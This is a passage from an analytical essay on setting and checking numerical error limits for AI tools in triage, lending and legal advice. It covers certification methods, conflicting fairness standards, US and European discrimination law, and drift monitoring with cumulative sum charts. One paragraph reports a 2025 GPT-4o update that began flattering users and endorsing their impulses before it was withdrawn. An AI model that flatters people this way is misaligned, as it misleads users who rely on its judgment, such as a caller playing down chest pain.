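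In 2025, England's regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The system may not propose case law, it needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work. The regulator set no numerical limit on errors. The ban on case law prevents invented precedents more reliably than a 1% limit would. It doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as claiming the wrong amount or missing a deadline, so the firm still has to check for those.

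S7263, a bill in New York's 2025–26 legislative session, would let people sue a chatbot's operator for harm caused by substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, including legal advice. Operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill would help people who have no one else to sue, but the cheapest way for an operator to protect itself would be to stop answering legal questions. Tenants facing a hearing without a lawyer would then lose the chatbot's correct answers along with its wrong ones.

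### Certifying a system against a fixed number

Levy and Perl (2026) object in *Bounding the Black Box* that none of the main AI laws and frameworks defines acceptable risk as a number or gives a way to check whether a system meets it. They propose a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, a public authority fixes a limit, δ, on the probability of failure. It also fixes ε, the range of small changes to an input that should not alter the system's answer. For a triage chatbot, ε might cover spelling mistakes and minor rewording. Levy and Perl, like Rudner, hold that data alone can't settle how much failure to accept.

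In the second stage, the developer tests the system against those figures:

1. It takes a sample of inputs that the system already classifies correctly.
2. It makes many slightly altered copies of each, within ε.
3. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
4. It checks that these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after rescaling them, and uses the curve to estimate how often a small change would produce a wrong answer.
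5. It averages the estimates and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The test needs no access to the system's inner workings, so an outside body can repeat it, including after an update.

Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking system. They borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, and ask for 99% confidence. The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that a sample average falls short of the true rate by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²) for *n* independent cases. Setting this to 1% gives

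*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

Levy and Perl note that a developer can work out the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it themselves. Estimating a rate to within one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, or some 73,000 years at a million tests a second.

Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious about rare events, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. A simpler test of a one-in-a-billion limit would still need about 4.6 billion independent cases with no failures, which is impractical for most purposes. Assuming a bell curve is not a safe alternative, because a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, where a sample contains almost no data to check the assumption. When a language model received text with random typing errors, the method estimated its stability at 94.44%, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The gap of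 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a limit of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

The proposal is more practical with ordinary limits. If a tool fails in 3% of cases and the limit is 5%, the margin can be up to 2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 5,800 cases, while an exact test would need fewer than 1,000.

A more serious problem is that the test starts only from inputs the system gets right. ChatGPT Health failed 28 of 32 attempts at one asthma case, and this method would leave those failures out. A triage tool that always missed the same 10% of emergencies could earn a certificate for its stability on the other 90%. Levy and Perl say the certificate also doesn't cover fairness, unfamiliar kinds of input or drift. They add that language models' scores often fail the bell-curve check when the text contains typing errors, and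 then the method can't support a formal certificate.

A regulator would therefore need an ordinary accuracy test on cases with known answers, and could use the certificate as an additional check on stability. The first stage is worth keeping in either case, because it requires an authority to state publicly how often a system may fail before anyone can certify it. Article 15 and SR 26-2 omit this step.

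### Clear numbers and their costs

A fixed number makes it harder to excuse a bad result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is about much larger dangers, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, but two of its arguments apply here. A limit set in advance makes it more likely that someone acts on the test results, and it stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues had to report that Verily's chatbot failed because there was a stated limit. Without one, the company could have announced that the chatbot recognised 93% of urgent cases.

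Koessler and colleagues also warn that limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. A supplier could fill its test with easy cases, or choose the trauma formula and add people with minor complaints. Regulators can make this harder by fixing the formula, limiting both kinds of error and keeping the test cases secret. In the eye-disease trial, an outside firm provided another safeguard by locking the software before the trial began and keeping the results from the manufacturer until the data were final.

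A limit that was demanding when a regulator set it can also become too lenient as tools improve. If the best triage tools come to miss 2% of emergencies, a 5% limit would let a service keep using one that misses more than twice as many. The performance that a limit governs can change too. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) found that under-triage in a large regional trauma system fell by 15.2% when new triage guidelines came in, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. A regulator could treat the limit as the worst acceptable result and require services to keep reducing errors below it wherever that is reasonably practicable, as HSE does for risks below its upper line.

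The hardest problem is that one limit rarely suits every place. *Implementation and performance of the South African Triage Scale* reports that over-triage at a Nairobi hospital fell from 71% to 62% after staff adopted a new triage system. Under-triage was 3.8% before and 7.8% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those results fall outside the American surgeons' guidelines, but the study questions whether the guidelines are the right standard for such a hospital. Where surgeons and beds are scarce, calling out a team unnecessarily may take it away from someone who is dying. A regulator could write separate limits for city hospitals, rural clinics and telephone lines. These would fit each setting better but would give suppliers a reason to argue that their product belongs in the most lenient category.

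## Checking how errors fall on different groups

A telephone service can meet a 5% limit on missed emergencies and still fail one group of callers far more often than the rest. Suppose 90% of emergencies come from group A and 10% from group B, and the triage tool misses 4% of A's emergencies and 14% of B's. Out of 1,000 emergencies, it misses 36 from A and 14 from B, for a total of 50, or 5%.

The overall limit does little to keep B's rate down. If the supplier improves the tool for A until it misses only 3%, B's rate can rise to 23% and the total will still be 5%. Some groups are so small that an overall limit doesn't protect them at all. For example, if people with a learning disability account for 2% of emergencies, a tool could miss all of theirs and still meet the limit if it missed no more than about 3% of everyone else's.

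The obvious remedy is to report each group's error rate separately. Someone then has to decide which of several possible rates should be equal across groups.

### Three standards of equal treatment

Equal missed-case rates would mean that the tool misses the same share of emergencies in every group, which is plainly not the case in the example above. Equal false-alarm rates would mean that it wrongly flags the same share of people who needed no action, such as loan applicants who would have repaid. Equal meaning of a score starts from the tool's output instead. If a credit model gives people a 20% chance of default, about 20 in 100 of them should default in every group.

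*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines "equalized odds" as equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. It also proposes a weaker standard, "equal opportunity", which requires equal error rates only among people with the favourable outcome. In lending, those are the people who would repay, so the lender must wrongly refuse them at the same rate in every group but may miss a larger share of defaulters in one group than in another. A triage service could protect patients in the same way by equalising the rate of missed emergencies and letting the rate of false alarms differ.

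The standards became famous through a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both were correct. She also proved that an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for two groups and have equal error rates for both if the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in these records (51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones).

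### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova's proof rests on one identity. In lending terms, let *p* be the share of applicants who would default, *m* the share of those defaulters whom the model misses, and *c* the share of refusals that are correct. Then

wrongful refusal rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *c*) / *c*] × (1 − *m*)

The model correctly refuses a share *p*(1 − *m*) of all applicants. For each correct refusal there are (1 − *c*)/*c* wrongful ones, so wrongful refusals make up *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)/*c* of all applicants. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who would have repaid, gives the rate of wrongful refusals among them.

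Suppose that in both groups half of all refusals are correct and the model misses 30% of defaulters, but 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Defaulters refused | 70 | 140 |
| Good applicants refused | 70 | 140 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 7.8% | 17.5% |

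In both groups, half of the refused applicants would have defaulted. But applicants who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be refused if they are from B. If the lender lowered their refusal rate in B to 7.8% while keeping half of its refusals correct, it would refuse only 62 of B's 200 defaulters instead of 140.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that doesn't depend on any cut-off. If scores mean what they should in each group, a group's average score equals its default rate. Now let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would default, and require both averages to be the same in A and B. With default rates of 10% and 20%, this gives two equations:

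0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.1

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Any real model violates at least one of the conditions unless the two groups default equally often.

These proofs are about exact equality, and a limit is a weaker requirement. A regulator could cap wrongful refusals at 20% in every group, and the lender in the table would comply without changing anything. With a 10% cap, it would fail for group B. The theorems therefore don't rule out limits for each group, but they explain why a tight limit may be hard to meet in the group with the higher base rate.

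Hardt and colleagues show how a lender could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. Under the cost formula, a lender that refuses applicants from A above a 10% chance of default and applicants from B above 15% treats a default as 9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal in A, but less than 6 times as bad in B. This could be justified, since applicants from B may have fewer other lenders to turn to, so that a wrongful refusal hurts them more. Without such a reason, two people with the same chance of repaying can get different answers because of their group, and many people would call that unfair too.

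### Unequal errors in lending

In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared American mortgage borrowers who posed the same credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, and the difference cost them over $450 million a year. Online lenders that rely heavily on algorithms ("FinTech" lenders) had price gaps similar to other lenders' on loans backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

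In a 2019 working paper with the same title, Bartlett and colleagues also examined approvals. They estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in the FinTech lenders' approvals. Someone who checked only who got a loan would have found no problem with those lenders and missed the extra interest they charged minority borrowers. The working paper estimated the interest gap on first-purchase mortgages at 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. That is small for any one borrower and hard to spot without comparing thousands of loans.

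Higher interest can also raise a group's base rate in the identity, because a borrower who pays more each month is more likely to fall behind. Some of a group's higher default rate may therefore come from the terms that lenders offered it. A model trained on those records would include that effect in its estimates of the borrowers' own risk.

Even an unbiased lender may know less about some applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that widely used American credit scores explained defaults less well for minority and low-income consumers, by 16% to 18% on one standard measure. Their model of the market suggests that the random error in a score is about twice as large for minority applicants, and that this accounts for roughly half of the estimated disparities in access to credit.

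A noisier score can cause more wrongful refusals even when it is right on average and everyone faces the same cut-off. Suppose two applicants each have a true default risk of 3%, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 4.8%. If the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the first applicant and 2 points for the second, the lender will wrongly refuse the first about 4% of the time and the second about 18% of the time.

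Blattner and Nelson found similar patterns with more advanced machine-learning models, and concluded that the main cause was the data in credit files rather than the scoring method. This limits what a better algorithm can achieve. Raising the cut-off for the second applicant's group would reduce wrongful refusals, but the lender would also approve more people whose true risk was high and whose scores happened to be too low. A lender could do better by finding more information, such as a record of rent payments, or by giving people with thin files a small first loan. Blattner and Nelson also suggest that some groups may need more opportunities to build a credit record.

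### Triage and legal advice

Human triage errors also fall unevenly. In the study of 5.3 million Californian emergency visits, Sax and colleagues found that staff were about 18% more likely to under-triage Black patients than white ones after adjusting for other differences, and about 5% more likely to over-triage them. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged. Applying a higher cut-off to Black patients would increase under-triage but reduce over-triage. Since both errors were more common, staff were probably also worse at judging how sick these patients were, much as lenders are worse at judging people with thin credit files.

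Current evidence on AI triage is less clear. The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race or gender, but its cases differed only in how they described the patient. Real patients from different groups may also use different words, have different illnesses and leave out different facts. The experiment in which one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk emergency patients down the queue suggests that errors could also be unequal if such details appear more often in some groups' records. A test written in fluent English can't measure how often a tool misses a heart attack when the caller describes it in a second language or through a relative.

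For legal advice, the clearest evidence is of differences by location. LLRX cites hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles and 61% for Sydney. At those rates, a service with nine users in Los Angeles for every one in Sydney would have reported an overall rate of about 47%, well below the rate for its Sydney users. Newer models may still have such a gap, since they were probably trained on much more American law than Australian law.

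There is much less evidence about dialect. A tenants' advice service could test its system by describing the same eviction problem in standard English, in a local dialect and in the English of someone still learning it, with identical facts in each. If the system identifies the tenant's defence in the first version but misses it in the others, the wording caused the error. If the service takes voice calls, it should test those too, because a transcription error can change the facts before they reach the model.

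### American law on unequal results

For about fifty years, American lending rules could treat a practice as discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the rule for credit came from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the recent changes, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need, and that no method with less unequal effects could reasonably have met that need equally well.

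Suppose a lender had two models that predicted default equally well, but one refused 20% of applicants from group B and the other refused 14%. The lender would have struggled to justify using the first under that rule. The rule gave lenders a reason to look for the second model, though it did not limit anyone's errors. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the rule spared applicants from having to prove it.

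In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed removing this test. It received about 64,500 comments and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026 in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), with an effective date of 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Lenders still break the law if they deliberately use a neutral factor, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for race.

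The CFPB argues that when the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, it has relied on phrases about the effects of a practice, and that the Act has no such phrase. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Court pointed to the same words in 1971, when it first accepted such a claim in an employment case. The CFPB also quotes a 1976 Senate report in which some legislators said they expected courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The report is good evidence of what those legislators intended, but judges today often give such reports little weight against the text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

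The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages. The Supreme Court recognised those claims in 2015. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's briefing for lenders, says that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact claims under the credit law, so private borrowers can still bring them. It advises lenders to keep monitoring results by group, which the CFPB still allows.

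But federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing these cases. An executive order of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules and leaving courts to decide whether such claims are valid (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also ended its enforcement in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

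The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington to challenge the credit rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another case (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states are keeping the old approach. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

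New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. The association claims that a challenger could rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not need to show a large or statistically meaningful gap (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It also argues that the safest way for lenders to comply would be to consider race in their decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was filed.

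The association has a point about separate cut-offs for racial groups, which would be the most direct way to equalise error rates but the hardest to defend in an American court. Its argument is weaker against searching for a better model. A lender can compare two models' results by group, choose the less unequal one and apply it to everyone without considering anybody's race. To make this comparison, however, American lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, because they often don't record it outside mortgage lending.

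### Europe and Britain

European law still covers unintended discrimination. EU directives ban indirect discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in the supply of goods and services, including loans. A neutral practice that puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Protection against discrimination in services on other grounds, such as age or disability, depends more on national law.

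The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for possible biases, and Article 13 requires their instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. A hospital could then learn, for example, that a triage tool misses 4% of one group's emergencies and 14% of another's. The Act doesn't state how large a gap is too large. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later.

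In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to lenders, health services and legal advisers, and covers more characteristics, including disability. Public bodies such as NHS hospitals must also consider how their decisions affect equality. A court would ask whether the service had a proportionate reason for using a tool with unequal results. These rules give hospitals a reason to measure the gap between groups but, like EU law, set no numerical limit on it.

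### Making one group worse off

The telephone service could satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates by raising A's missed-case rate to 14%, the same as B's. Among 1,000 emergencies, the tool would then miss 90 more from A and catch no more from B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it seems to help no one.

Nobody is likely to make a tool worse for group A on purpose to narrow its gap with group B, but a developer who trains a model to minimise that gap may do so to some extent by accident. A lender might also close a gap in approvals by refusing more applicants from the favoured group. Setting a maximum error rate for each group avoids the problem, because making the tool worse for A does not help it meet the limit for B.

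The choice is harder when one group gains and another loses. Suppose the service moves some of its nurses from general call-backs to callers from B. It now misses 5% of A's emergencies and 6% of B's. Among 1,000 emergencies, it misses 45 from A and 6 from B, one more in total than before. The change greatly reduces the risk for B's patients and slightly raises it for each of A's. Someone who counts only the total should reject the change, while someone who gives priority to people at the highest risk could reasonably accept it. The change would breach the original 5% limit, since the overall rate is now 5.1%.

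Sometimes the service can avoid the choice. If nurses miss 8% of emergencies in both groups, the service could let the tool answer calls from A and have nurses answer calls from B. The service would then miss 36 emergencies from A and 8 from B, so B would do better than with the tool and A would do no worse. This is reasonable when the groups are callers with and without an interpreter. It would be much harder to justify, and probably illegal, if the service had to sort callers by race.

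### Groups too small to measure

Separate limits matter most for small groups, which are also the hardest to test. If a tool misses 14 of 100 emergencies in group B, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 8% to 22%. In a smaller group with 20 emergencies, even 3 misses (15%) could be due to chance, because a tool with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 3 or more about 8% of the time.

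The result depends on whether the regulator or the supplier has the burden of proof. If a regulator may act only after showing that a group's miss rate is above 5%, it will rarely be able to act for the smallest groups. If the supplier has to show that the rate is below 5%, a tool with a true miss rate of 4% would need about 2,700 emergencies from group B for an 80% chance of passing. In the invented service, collecting that many would require about 540,000 calls.

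One solution is to set a looser ceiling for each group than for the whole population. With a 5% overall limit and a 10% ceiling for every group, checking the same tool would require only about 120 emergencies from B. With enough cases, the check would still have detected that the 14% rate in the opening example was too high. This ceiling would give B weaker protection than A gets in practice, but it would be better than a stricter limit that nobody can check.

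The service can also seek out more cases from small groups instead of waiting for them to call, or combine several years of records if the tool has not changed. Combining similar groups is riskier. Pooling everyone who speaks limited English makes a larger sample, but its average may hide the error rate for speakers of one language.

Dividing people more finely produces more false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two languages make 80 combinations. Even if the tool worked equally well for all of them, about four would look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level. The service should name the groups it's most worried about before testing, and treat any other gap it finds as a reason to collect more cases.

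### How the four methods treat the worse-off group

A human baseline can carry past unfairness into the new system. Suppose the nurses miss 4% of group A's emergencies and 14% of group B's. A tool that misses 3% and 20% would beat their overall rate, 4.7% against 5%, although it is much worse for B. Comparing each group separately would rule that tool out, but a tool that matched the nurses exactly would pass, and B's rate would still be 14%. A credit model could likewise pass by being no worse than loan officers who turn away creditworthy minority applicants. The service could instead require the tool to miss no more than 4% of emergencies in either group. That is fairer, but there may be no tool that can meet it if B's emergencies are harder to recognise by telephone.

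ALARP has a different weakness because it adds up harm across patients. In the earlier example of a service with a million users and 20,000 emergencies, preventing one missed emergency is worth £40,000, a fiftieth of the value of preventing a death. Suppose the service can spend £2.4 million to lower one group's missed-case rate by a percentage point. For A, that prevents 180 missed emergencies, worth £7.2 million, so the service must do it. For B, it prevents 20, worth £800,000, so the cost is three times the benefit and the service might be able to refuse. Each patient in B would have gained as much as each patient in A, but B has fewer patients to share the cost.

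A cap on individual risk is meant to prevent this, but HSE's is too high to do so here. If B makes up a tenth of users, their yearly risk of an avoidable death is about 56 in a million, compared with 16 in a million for A. Both are below HSE's upper limit of 100 in a million. The service would need a lower cap, or a rule that a higher risk in one group justifies spending more per death prevented. *Edwards* offers some support for such a rule, since the court gave cost less weight as the risk grew.

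Of the four methods, only deliberation can openly settle which kind of equality matters. A panel could compare 36 missed emergencies in group A and 14 in group B with 45 in A and 6 in B, and explain its choice. But a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If the organiser recruits members of such a group separately, it needs to decide beforehand how much their answers will count, because those answers would hardly change the median of the whole panel.

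A regulator's limit protects a small group only if it applies to that group. A limit of 5% on missed emergencies overall would allow the 14%, but an added limit of 10% in any listed group would rule it out. The regulator would have to publish the list, specify who pays for the extra test cases, and decide what happens when a tool passes for A and fails for B. Banning the tool could deprive A's patients of a system that serves them well. Allowing it only for A would keep that benefit, but the supplier might then have little reason to improve it for B. The regulator could permit the tool for A on condition that nurses answer B's calls at the supplier's expense until it passes for both.

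## Detecting slow degradation and revising the limit

A triage tool can pass its tests for every group at launch and fail for several of them within a year, even if nobody has changed its cut-off. A service therefore has to keep measuring failure rates after launch. It also has to find out why a rate changed, because a remedy for one cause of drift may not fix another.

### Why failure rates drift

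Sometimes the patients change. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a model that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When COVID-19 arrived, the hospitals cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients, yet alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those alerts were probably right, since the remaining patients were sicker, but COVID-19 also causes fever and fast breathing without the bacterial infection that doctors were looking for.

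Medical practice can change too. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey et al., 2013) examined about 300,000 British heart operations performed between 2001 and 2011. Patients got older and sicker, so the average risk of death predicted by EuroSCORE, a widely used model, rose from under 6% to over 7%. But the actual death rate fell from about 4% to under 3%, because surgery had improved. A surgeon who only kept pace with colleagues would have looked better every year against those predictions.

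A model can drift in this way and still rank people correctly. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven still distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A service that sets its cut-off with the cost formula needs accurate probabilities. With these models it would treat too many people, and a test of the ranking would show no decline.

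Credit models can deteriorate for years before anyone loses money. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2011) found that American mortgages for people with weak credit records got worse in each of the six years before the crisis, even after adjusting for borrowers' recorded characteristics and the state of the economy. Rising house prices hid the decline, since borrowers who fell behind could often sell or refinance.

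Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) offer a partial explanation in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. A model fitted to loans from the late 1990s increasingly underestimated defaults on later ones. By then lenders were selling more of their loans to investors, who saw only a few recorded facts such as the credit score. Lenders therefore had less reason to find out anything else, and two borrowers with the same score, ten years apart, might have gone through very different checks.

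A recession can also make a model's probabilities wrong all at once. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 4.8%. If a recession doubles everyone's risk and the scores stay the same, the lender will accept people whose real risk is as high as 9.6%, and lose an average of about 300 on each loan at that level. If it corrects the scores, it will refuse a new group of applicants, more than 90% of whom would have repaid.

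Changes in a language model's behaviour often come from its supplier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer could have deleted the marks in seconds, but they would have broken any software that ran the code automatically.

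Those models are long obsolete, but suppliers still update their products, and their own tests can miss the resulting changes in behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off. A triage chatbot built on such a model might become more likely to agree with a caller who plays down chest pain.

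Legal answers go out of date even if the model and its users stay the same. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 abolished "no-fault" evictions of private tenants in England from 1 May 2026. A chatbot that kept explaining the old rules would have become wrong that day, and a test whose answers nobody had updated would have marked its outdated advice as correct.

Finally, people may check a system less carefully as they get used to it. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) reports this risk after a year of trials with seven AI products. In the earlier ALARP example, a tool missed 1,000 of 20,000 emergencies, and nurses caught 400 of those by calling people back. If the nurses came to trust the tool and caught only 200, the service would miss 4% of emergencies instead of 3%, but an audit of the tool alone would not detect the change.

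### Why a monthly check misses a slow rise

Suppose the telephone service audits 200 emergencies a month against a 5% limit. If the tool's true failure rate is 5%, the standard error of each month's result is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. If the rate instead starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 points a month, it reaches the limit after 10 months and 6% after 20, but each monthly increase is only about a fifteenth of the standard error.

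The service could act whenever a month's result is above 5%. A tool with a true miss rate of 4% would trigger a warning nearly one month in five, and staff would probably learn to ignore them. If the service instead waited for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, it would need at least 16 misses in a month, or 8%. A tool whose true miss rate had risen to 6% would have only about a 15% chance of reaching that number in any given month.

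A trend line combines the monthly results, but it takes time to detect a change. After two years, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.045 percentage points a month, so a rise of 0.1 points a month would barely be distinguishable from chance. By then the tool would be missing more than 6% of emergencies.

### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a faster method, now called the cumulative sum chart. The service keeps a running score that goes up with each miss and down with each emergency the tool catches. The size of each step depends on the two failure rates the service wants to tell apart, here an acceptable 4% and an unacceptable 8%.

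1. A miss is twice as likely at 8% as at 4%, so each one adds ln(0.08/0.04), or 0.693.
2. A correct result is slightly less likely at 8%, so each one adds ln(0.92/0.96), which is −0.043.
3. If the total would fall below zero, the service sets it to zero. A good year therefore can't build up credit that hides a bad one.
4. When the total reaches a chosen height, the service investigates or acts.

In a typical month with a 4% miss rate, 8 misses add 5.5 and 192 correct results subtract 8.2, so the total stays near zero most of the time. At 8%, 16 misses add 11.1 and 184 correct results subtract 7.8, so the total rises by about 3.3 a month.

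Between those rates there is a point where the steps balance. Setting 0.693*p* equal to 0.043(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 5.8%. Below that rate the total tends to drift back to zero, although a run of bad luck can still trigger an alarm. With an alarm height of 5, the average wait is roughly as follows:

| True missed-case rate | Emergencies audited before an alarm | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14,000 | 6 years |
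| 5% | 2,300 | 1 year |
| 5.5% | 1,200 | 6 months |
| 6% | 780 | 4 months |
| 8% | 260 | 6 weeks |

A tool that misses 5.5% of emergencies is over the limit, but it would run for six months on average before the alarm. Whoever chose to compare 4% with 8% accepted that delay, perhaps without noticing. Comparing 4% with 6% would lower the balance point to 4.9%. But with the height set to keep false alarms as rare as before, the service would still need about 1,000 emergencies to detect a rate of 5.5%, and it would detect 8% slightly later. To detect a rate of 5.5% much sooner, the service would have to audit more cases.

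With a lower alarm height, the chart detects degradation sooner but gives more false alarms. At a height of 3, it would detect a rate of 8% in about three weeks but would give a false alarm about every eight months when the true rate was 4%. A service could use both heights, looking for a cause at 3 and restricting the tool at 5.

Small groups remain the hardest to protect. If one group accounts for 20 of the 200 audited emergencies, a separate chart for that group would take about 13 months to detect a jump from 4% to 8%. If the service can't audit more of that group's calls, it may have to accept more false alarms for that group to get a faster warning.

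*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner and colleagues, 2000) adapts the method for surgeons whose patients differ in risk. A death adds less to the total if the patient was already very likely to die. The same adjustment would stop a triage tool from triggering an alarm just because a flu season brought harder calls. But if callers' symptoms permanently become harder to recognise, an adjusted chart may stay flat even as the tool tells more people with emergencies to wait at home.

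### When the outcome arrives too late

The chart works for triage because hospital records can show within days that a caller had an emergency. A lender that counts defaults within 12 months has to wait a year for each result. Suppose it makes 600 loans a month and its default rate rises from 5% to 8% in January. By the time it has a full year's record for the January loans, it has made another 7,200, which will produce 216 more defaults than at the old rate.

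Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier warning, though not always a reliable one. In 2020, American law required lenders that agreed to postpone payments to keep reporting accounts as up to date if they had been so before, so a borrower's record could look sound even after their income had stopped.

Lenders also watch whether their applicants have changed. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each score band now (*a*) with the share when the lender built the model (*e*):

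index = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Lenders conventionally treat a population stability index below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major change. Suppose the share of high-risk applicants rises from 20% to 30%, while the middle band falls from 50% to 45% and the low-risk band from 30% to 25%. The index is only 0.055, although the high-risk share has grown by half. If the mix stayed the same, the index would be zero even if every applicant became twice as likely to default. The index is useful as a prompt to look further, but a low value is weak evidence that the model still works.

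In legal advice, the operator may never learn the outcome, because a tenant who loses a case six months after talking to a chatbot may not connect the two. The operator can have lawyers check a sample of recent answers each month, and separately test the system on a fixed set of questions. If accuracy falls on the fixed questions, the supplier has probably changed something or the law has changed. If it falls only on real conversations, users are more likely to be asking different things. The operator has to keep the fixed questions secret and update the answer key whenever the law changes.

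### How the four methods cope with decline

Suppose a triage tool gradually goes from missing 4% of emergencies to missing 7%, while the nurses who used to answer the calls lose practice and go from 8% to 9%. If the baseline is the nurses' current miss rate, the tool passes throughout.

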